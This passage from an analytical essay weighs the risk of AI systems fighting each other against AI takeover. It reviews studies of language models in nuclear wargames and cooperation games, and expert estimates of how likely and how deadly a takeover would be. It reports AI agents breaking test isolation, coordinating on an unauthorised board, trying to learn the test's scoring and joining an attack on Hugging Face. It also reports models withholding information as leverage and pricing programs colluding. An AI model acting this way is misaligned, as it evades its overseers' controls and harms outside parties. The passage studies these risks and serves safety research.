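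In the games between copies of the same AI, sharing a model did not make the players allies. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and one had defeated the other by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. However, the rules had given the players opposed goals, and copies that chose their own goals might not have disagreed.

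The rules also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more violent action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A side with a large enough advantage won outright. Making a concession therefore moved a player towards defeat, while the millions of people a nuclear strike would kill were fictional. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation, for example by telling a model that its opportunity might not come again.

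Payne considers a related objection, that the Cold War setting influenced the models, and replies that each of the three models behaved differently in the same setting. This fair reply also applies to the scoring, but it shows only that the choice of model matters as well as the rules. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested.

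### The same question without an opponent

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less support for nuclear weapons. They asked eight models to advise a state in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. About half the scenarios were crises, in which a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. They collected about 380,000 answers by varying the state and some of the wording and asking every question five times. In the crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Each model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

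GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games against opponents and in under 2 per cent of its answers as an adviser.

The number of choices in each game explains part of the gap. Games in the first study lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 32 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 48 per cent of games would include at least one, which is about half the 95 per cent that Payne observed. The scoring and an opponent who kept escalating probably explain the rest.

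The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of a crisis question only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This fits poorly with bargaining theory, which assumes that each side has a fixed idea of what it would fight for. If a government handed its decisions to such a model, neither the government nor its rivals could work out what the model would accept.

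The models' advice depended heavily on which state they were advising. Averaged over the eight models, 31 per cent of answers advising North Korea recommended a nuclear threat or strike, compared with about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as an option changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

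A model could advise restraint in a crisis and still oppose arms control. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended refusing to cooperate with arms control in 69 per cent. The second figure may be too high. When the researchers repeated a few of the arms-control questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

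No model in this benchmark faced another AI, and there were no human answers to compare with. However, Payne cites an earlier experiment, by Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

All of this concerns AI systems acting for states, as in the flash war that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine. It gives governments good reasons to keep language models out of military decisions. But if a model playing a president acts aggressively because the rules reward it, that doesn't show that the model has goals of its own.

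### Whether more capable models cooperate less

More intelligent people tended to cooperate more in repeated games. Several researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI models, and some think they have found the opposite.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game. Seven agents running on the same model each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared one pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens (1.6 ÷ 7) for each token it put in. Each agent therefore earned most by contributing nothing, although all of them would earn more if everyone contributed everything than if no one contributed. Before each round, the agents chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other and a group without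 that power.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, contributed less than older kinds of model. Over 15 rounds, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment with a similar design. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 13.7, and those running on its reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. o1-mini's explanation was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct. The instructions had not mentioned any other goal.

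The paper's title overstates these results, though. The researchers ran another reasoning model, o3-mini, at three increasing levels of reasoning, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. If reasoning itself corrupted the agents, the figures should have fallen. The last figure comes from a single run, so this isn't strong evidence that reasoning helps either. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they differ in many ways besides how much they reason.

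#### When helping costs nothing

A public goods game tempts players to be selfish. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment without that temptation. Ten copies of one model each held some of 100 pieces of information, and each had tasks that required four particular pieces. The instructions told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole group. To do so, an agent only had to request the pieces it lacked, send the pieces others requested, and hand in finished tasks. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece, and it kept its own copy.

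A simple program that followed this policy completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds, while copies of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, completed 34. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. The table gives each group's output as a share of the simple program's.

| Model | Agents asked and answered | Program asked, agents answered | Agents asked, program answered |
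|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly at whichever half of the task it had to do, so it was just not very good at the task. The copies of o3 did almost perfectly when the program answered requests on their behalf, so they understood how to ask for information and hand in tasks. But they failed when their only job was to help each other. In their private reasoning, they described information as leverage or a bargaining chip, although the game had no market and they earned nothing by withholding it. o3 explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage in 39 per cent of its recorded thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in none of theirs.

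Unwillingness is a less convincing explanation for o3-mini, because its copies answered about 95 per cent of requests when they ran the whole exchange themselves. They may have had trouble keeping up with the automated program, which sent requests to every holder of every missing piece.

Small changes helped a lot. Paying an agent a tenth of a task's value for each piece it sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Stating the best policy explicitly doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' earnings, along with some other information, improved most models' results, which suggests that agents had done poorly partly because they treated colleagues as competitors. But it reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15 per cent, perhaps because its copies had been using that information to coordinate.

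Across the eight models in the experiment, output had almost no correlation (0.16) with general ability, as measured by a popular ranking of chatbots. With so few models, the experiment could easily miss a real connection in either direction. It therefore shows only that ability does not guarantee cooperation, which is a weaker claim than the one the paper's title suggests.

#### Twenty-five models and thirty-eight games

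Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested many more models, from seven developers. They all played auctions and coordination games in much the same way, but differed in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play the prisoner's dilemma only once.

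A model's developer was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than its size or reasoning ability. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. But GPT-5.4, a larger and newer model, cooperated 48 per cent of the time, which makes the OpenAI trend less clear. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's more capable models cooperated much more than its cheaper ones. These results show no general tendency for more capable models to cooperate more or less.

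Behaviour in the last round may matter more for takeover risk than the averages do. The players knew how many rounds each game had, usually ten, so they could cheat in the last one without facing consequences later. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in about 57 per cent of final rounds, whereas people usually do so in 10 to 20 per cent.

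Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to behave well for as long as people could switch them off, and Gemini's play follows a similar pattern on a very small scale. But it was also the correct way to play the game, so it isn't evidence of hostility. Claude's play might reflect a lasting preference for cooperation or, as Affonso allows, a failure to think ahead about the last round.

The nine most advanced models played each kind of match only once, and only against fixed strategies such as copying the opponent's last move. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how they would treat a simple program than of how they would treat each other. The other 16 models did play among themselves. The paper's match totals are also inconsistent, which is a reason for some caution about the details.

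#### What a longer memory does

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that remembering earlier rounds of a repeated game often harmed cooperation between AI agents, although it ought to help by letting a player reward good behaviour and punish bad. Copies of seven openly available models played four games for up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many earlier rounds the agents could see. The agents knew that each round had a 99 per cent chance of leading to another, so they had good reason to cooperate.

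Cooperation fell as the agents' memory grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time with a memory of two rounds and 21 per cent with a memory of 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or higher regardless of memory length.

Liu and colleagues think cooperation starts to decline when one agent defects and the other retaliates. Agents with a short memory soon lose the record of both acts, while those with a long memory keep seeing it and responding to it for many rounds. When the researchers replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, much of the cooperation returned, so the length of the text was not the cause. A long memory often harmed cooperation less when agents answered without reasoning step by step, perhaps because they had less opportunity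 to reason their way into distrust.

Training could also reverse the effect. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small model that had done badly in all four games, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in one of those games. With a memory of 80 rounds, its cooperation then rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in every game, including the three it had not been trained on. Nearly all the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

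#### Why the results conflict

Llama 3.3 70B appears in three of these studies, and how much it cooperated varied between them. In the public goods game it was the most generous model. When given a long memory, it was among the models that kept cooperating in several games. But in Affonso's tests it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and 22 per cent after its opponent had defected.

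The tests differed in ways that ought to matter. In the first, agents could reward each other. In the second, agents were instructed to aim for long-term rewards, and the game was likely to continue. In the third, they knew when the game would end. The researchers also defined a more capable model differently, as one that reasons for longer, ranks higher with users, is newer or larger, or remembers more. There is no reason to expect all of these traits to have the same effect.

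Claude models were among the most cooperative in the small games, but Claude Sonnet 4 was the most successful aggressor in the nuclear crises without a deadline. A model's cooperation score in a laboratory game is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave as a military commander.

These experiments offer little evidence that more intelligent machines will be either more peaceful or more warlike. Training and circumstances mattered more than ability. This is mildly encouraging, since developers control the training and owners control many of the circumstances. However, OpenAI's and Google's small models moved in opposite directions over a few generations, and Affonso found no sign that either company intended this.

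A larger gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments compared how a model treats another AI with how it treats a person in the same position. The danger of a takeover by rival systems depends on how those two differ.

### Cooperation that people did not want

Researchers usually count cooperation between models as a success, but it may harm other people. For example, two AI agents that set prices for competing shops face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high for customers.

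Software much simpler than today's language models has learned to collude on prices. Affonso cites work by Calvano and colleagues, whose pricing programs learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. They arrived at collusive prices although nobody had programmed them to collude. Each program only has to learn that cutting its price leads to lower profits later, so programs can collude without conspiring.

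The models that rank highest for cooperation are not necessarily the safest. A model that cooperates reliably, forgives an occasional lapse and keeps its side of a bargain to the end could be an excellent colleague, but it could also be an effective member of a cartel, whereas a model that always defects would be useless in a conspiracy.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of agents cooperating on a large scale against their owner's wishes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, examines how the agents dealt with each other. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

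METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. This helps explain why they cooperated, since an agent lost nothing by sharing what it learned about the scoring and could expect to learn from the others in return. The copies of o3 in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues also had nothing to lose by sharing their information, but they withheld it despite instructions to cooperate. The agents in July shared theirs even though they were supposed to be alone. The models and tasks were different, so the contrast proves little by itself, but it fits the finding that a small reward for sharing changed o3's behaviour more than better instructions did.

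The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Investigators read the agents' messages, as critics of the takeover argument would expect, but only after the attack was over.

The incident strongly supports one part of the case about takeover, that large numbers of agents from one developer can organise themselves without permission. It supports the rest less well, because these agents had the same owner and the same test to pass, so they had little to quarrel about. Nothing in the episode shows that OpenAI's agents would have cooperated with Google's or Anthropic's, as Yudkowsky's argument about rival superintelligences requires. About 500 of the agents that used the board took no part in the attack, but the numbers alone don't show whether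 they declined, were busy with something else or never heard about it. The difference matters because an agent that refuses to join might be persuaded to warn people, which Drexler and Brin would like to encourage.

### The missing case

As of December 2026, no known public report describes AI agents attacking a rival's AI agents on their own initiative. In the several known incidents of agents acting against people's interests, the agents targeted servers, websites and employees' accounts belonging to people and organisations.

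The count is less informative than it looks. Agents constantly encounter computers owned by people, but other companies' agents have rarely blocked them from getting something they needed. An attack on another agent might also be hard to recognise. If one company's shopping agent fed false information to another's, both owners might see only a bad purchase. A company whose agent lost such a conflict would also have little reason to disclose it.

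AI systems are getting more opportunities to come into conflict. Affonso describes shopping assistants that already buy things for their users, and markets where AI agents are beginning to negotiate on both sides. Disputes in these markets would mostly be about money, and an agent could cheat another without damaging it. But they would provide evidence about how rival agents with different owners treat each other, and there is little such evidence so far.

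Agents might also attack each other because someone told them to. Affonso cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with 79 to 98 per cent of requests to be dishonest, while people complied with 42 per cent. An AI might therefore be more likely than an employee to comply if its owner asked it to sabotage a competitor's agent.

In the experiments described here, the models could sometimes fight each other and sometimes cooperate, but they never had to choose between acting against a rival AI and acting against a human. A better experiment would put agents from different companies in one environment where they all need a limited resource, such as computing time, that a person controls. The agents could then share the resource, disable each other, or work together to take control of it from the person.

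## How likely and how harmful each danger is judged to be

Estimates of the two dangers rest on judgment because there are no direct experiments. The best-known estimates cover both dangers together. A few people have tried to divide the total, but mostly in ways that don't separate AI conflict from AI takeover.

### A survey from before ChatGPT

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They published the results in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Respondents had to imagine that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and say how likely each of these explanations was:

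- A single hostile AI quickly became able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems, which training had accidentally taught to seek influence, pushed people aside once they were capable enough.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about, and people permanently lost some of their influence.
- People fought a war that would not have ended in catastrophe without advances in AI.
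- Someone deliberately misused AI in some other way.
- Something else happened.

The median answer was 10 to 12.5 per cent for each of the first five explanations and 20 per cent for the last. War therefore looked about as likely as any single way of losing control to AI. But the first three all involve misaligned systems, and the median respondent gave them 50 per cent in total, at least four times the figure for war.

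The war in this survey is between humans, whose deliberate actions cause the catastrophe. Respondents had no separate option for AI systems fighting over their own goals, and might have put such a fight under the second explanation or the last. The answers suggest that these researchers worried more about takeover than about people using AI in war, which is only one kind of AI conflict.

The respondents also disagreed a great deal. Each explanation received 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, while 89 per cent of respondents gave at least two explanations 10 per cent or less. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledged that the explanations might not be mutually exclusive, and advised readers to treat the results with caution. The survey is also dated, since the respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT came out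 and almost six years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Later attempts to divide the risk

In 2023, Christiano guessed that there was a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance that most people would die because of one. He gave a 9 per cent chance that most people would die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. The two chances of mass death are nearly equal. He warned that his numbers changed from day to day, and he published them three years before his lectures about a high risk of takeover.

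*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, divides the risk more finely. It starts with forecasts from the website Metaculus. Forecasters there gave a 38 per cent chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46 per cent chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened. Multiplying the two gives about 17 per cent. The essay divides this by a 65 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, which gives a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives by then. Its writers used their own guesses to split up the 26 per cent:

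| | People lose control of AI | People keep control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity could recover | 3.3% | 10.9% |
| Humanity could not recover | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% |

In this table, catastrophes with AI under human control are almost twice as likely as those where people lose control, but only about 36 per cent of the first kind are unrecoverable, compared with about 63 per cent of the second. The writers assumed this difference in recoverability because they supposed that people who still controlled an AI would have some means of limiting the damage. They later said they should have talked to at least a few researchers instead of relying so much on published work.

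The columns also don't correspond to war and takeover. The essay counts a war as a loss of control if automated armies escalate by accident, as in a flash war, or if a misaligned AI causes a nuclear war. A war that a government deliberately starts with the help of AI goes in the other column.

Other writers divide the risk similarly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* treats an extinction-level war fought with obedient AI as misuse, separate from takeover. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6 per cent, and considers separately the chance that people will use AI to do so. Both works sort the risks by whether people control the AI rather than by whom it fights. A war between two escaped systems would probably count as loss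 of control, so adding up only the cases outside that category would understate the danger from AI conflict.

### Categories that overlap

Some forecasters count a disaster under every cause that contributed to it. In October 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that various causes would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. They gave war 23 per cent and AI 10 per cent. If AI invented a biological weapon that an army used in a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and war. The chance of a disaster from either AI or war could therefore be anywhere from 23 per cent, if every AI disaster was also a war, to 33 per cent, if none was.

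The forecasters' individual estimates for AI ranged from 1 to 40 per cent. Part of the disagreement may have been about what to count. One forecaster explicitly included wars fought with AI alongside takeovers and misuse, while another was unsure whether wars caused by AI should count. The figure for war also includes wars in which AI plays no important part, so it is not an estimate of AI conflict.

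*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger and newer exercise with the same difficulty. In late 2025, 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. Either an AI takeover or a war between AI systems could involve all of these. The experts judged each of the 24 risks more than 5 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe. Those chances add up to more than 120 per cent, so they make sense only if some of the risks can occur together, either as separate disasters or as parts of the same one.

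### One number for everything

Most of the estimates that made news in 2026 were single figures for the total risk. In September, Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 per cent over the same period, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, also said 10 per cent, The Korea Times reported.

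Hinton mentioned viruses, cyberattacks and "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to". That sounds like a fear of AI turning on people, but he did not say how much of his 10 per cent estimate for extinction came from it. The estimate could combine a 9 per cent chance of extinction through AI takeover with a 1 per cent chance through AI war, or the reverse. More such estimates would not show which danger is greater, even if they all agreed.

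The same gap affects surveys of a much broader group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. One participant, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that it was still worth knowing whether most AI researchers considered extinction a concern. Both points are reasonable. An overall estimate of extinction risk can help a government decide how seriously to take AI, but not whether to spend money on preventing wars between AI systems or on preventing a takeover.

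There is little agreement about the totals either. Hinton has called such numbers wild guesses. The 2026 International AI Safety Report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous", so even experts who agree that the danger is real may be picturing different events.

### How mixed cases decide the ranking

Suppose researchers could look at many possible futures and found 75 that ended in catastrophe. In 30 of them, AI systems took over without fighting each other. In 20, AI systems fought a war but did not take over. In the other 25, both things happened, for example because one system won the war and then ruled the survivors. The ranking depends on where the researchers put those 25:

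| Mixed cases count as | AI war | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| War only | 45 | 30 |
| Takeover only | 20 | 55 |
| Both | 45 | 55 |

Two researchers could therefore agree about all 75 futures and still give opposite answers. If they divided the mixed cases between the two headings, war would need more than 70 per cent of them to have the higher total.

For someone deciding what to prevent, it is more useful to ask what would have happened without the war or without the takeover. If each of the 25 mixed catastrophes needed both, preventing all AI wars would avert 45 catastrophes and preventing all takeovers would avert 55. If the winning systems would have taken over anyway, preventing the wars would avert only 20. This question can't be answered from the estimates above alone, because it requires a view about causes as well as frequency.

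### Whether a takeover would kill everyone

The amount of harm is just as disputed as the likelihood. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would destroy them. It could use the energy in living things, and if it built structures around the sun to collect sunlight, the Earth would freeze. It would also have reason to stop people from building a rival, the motive that A. Nobody describes. Horses survived the arrival of cars because some people like horses, but Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly about humans is nearly as hard as solving alignment completely.

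In the most detailed reply, a commenter whom the others call only Paul, evidently Paul Christiano, puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, not 99. This matches Christiano's 2023 estimates, in which most people die in half of all takeovers.

He argues that a very capable AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Because the universe is expanding, a delay puts some distant resources permanently out of reach, but he guesses that killing everyone would gain the AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people willingly spend far more on animals, religious traditions and other things of no practical use to them. An AI that cared about people only a tiny bit might therefore let them live.

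AI systems as a whole would lose very little from a month's delay, but if they are fighting each other, a system that waits a month while its rival expands could lose most of what it hoped to get. It might also need to seize food, land or power stations from people to win. Christiano called this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, because a single AI might gain a decisive advantage before such a fight could develop.

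If Christiano is right, a large share of the deaths in a takeover would result from conflict between AI systems. Those deaths belong among the mixed cases, and his 50 per cent figure cannot be used as the death toll of a takeover without such conflict.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AI takes over. He puts the chance of extinction if that happens at about 25 per cent, and expects about 35 per cent of people to die in the other 75 per cent of cases. The average is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 per cent.

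Greenblatt thinks an AI would be about 85 per cent likely to have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, because it cared about them or because another powerful being would reward it for doing so. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or because rival systems were racing to expand and could not coordinate. Even an AI that wanted people to survive might kill many of them while seizing power. Failed attempts could also kill people. He thinks that more rogue systems would make it more likely that one of them would benefit from mass deaths, for instance in a pandemic.

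A commenter on the notes gives no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would care even a little. Levin also disagrees with Greenblatt on important points in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, and in what appears to be his full reply, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die after a takeover. One person's estimates can also change quickly. A commenter under Soares's post put the chance of a takeover killing more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, then at about a third, and in a later edit at about 20 per cent.

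### Survivors and the chance of recovery

Past wars have left most of humanity alive. *Can a war cause human extinction?* puts combatant deaths between 1914 and 1918 at 9.28 million, about 0.5 per cent of the world's population, which still grew during those years. Greenblatt expects an AI takeover to kill half of humanity on average. An AI war that killed 0.5 per cent would have to be 100 times as likely as a takeover to cause as many expected deaths, and one that killed 10 per cent would have to be five times as likely.

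An AI war could be far deadlier than either example, particularly if it left the Earth uninhabitable. Even if some people survived, civilisation might not recover. The 2023 contest essay suggests that losing 95 per cent of humanity would be enough to end civilisation, because the survivors could not easily reach the remaining fossil fuels. But if the war left many people alive and no AI in charge, they could rebuild and decide whether to build such systems again.

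A takeover would remove that freedom even if nobody died. Greenblatt therefore doubts that the difference between a takeover killing 25 per cent of people and one killing 90 per cent matters much for most decisions, since humanity would lose control of its future either way.

Some people would weigh the losses differently. A commenter on Soares's post argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares suspected that people would change their minds if they thought about it longer. Someone who mainly wants to survive could reasonably prefer a bloodless takeover to a war that killed a billion people and left the rest free, while someone who mainly cares about humanity's long-term future could prefer the war.
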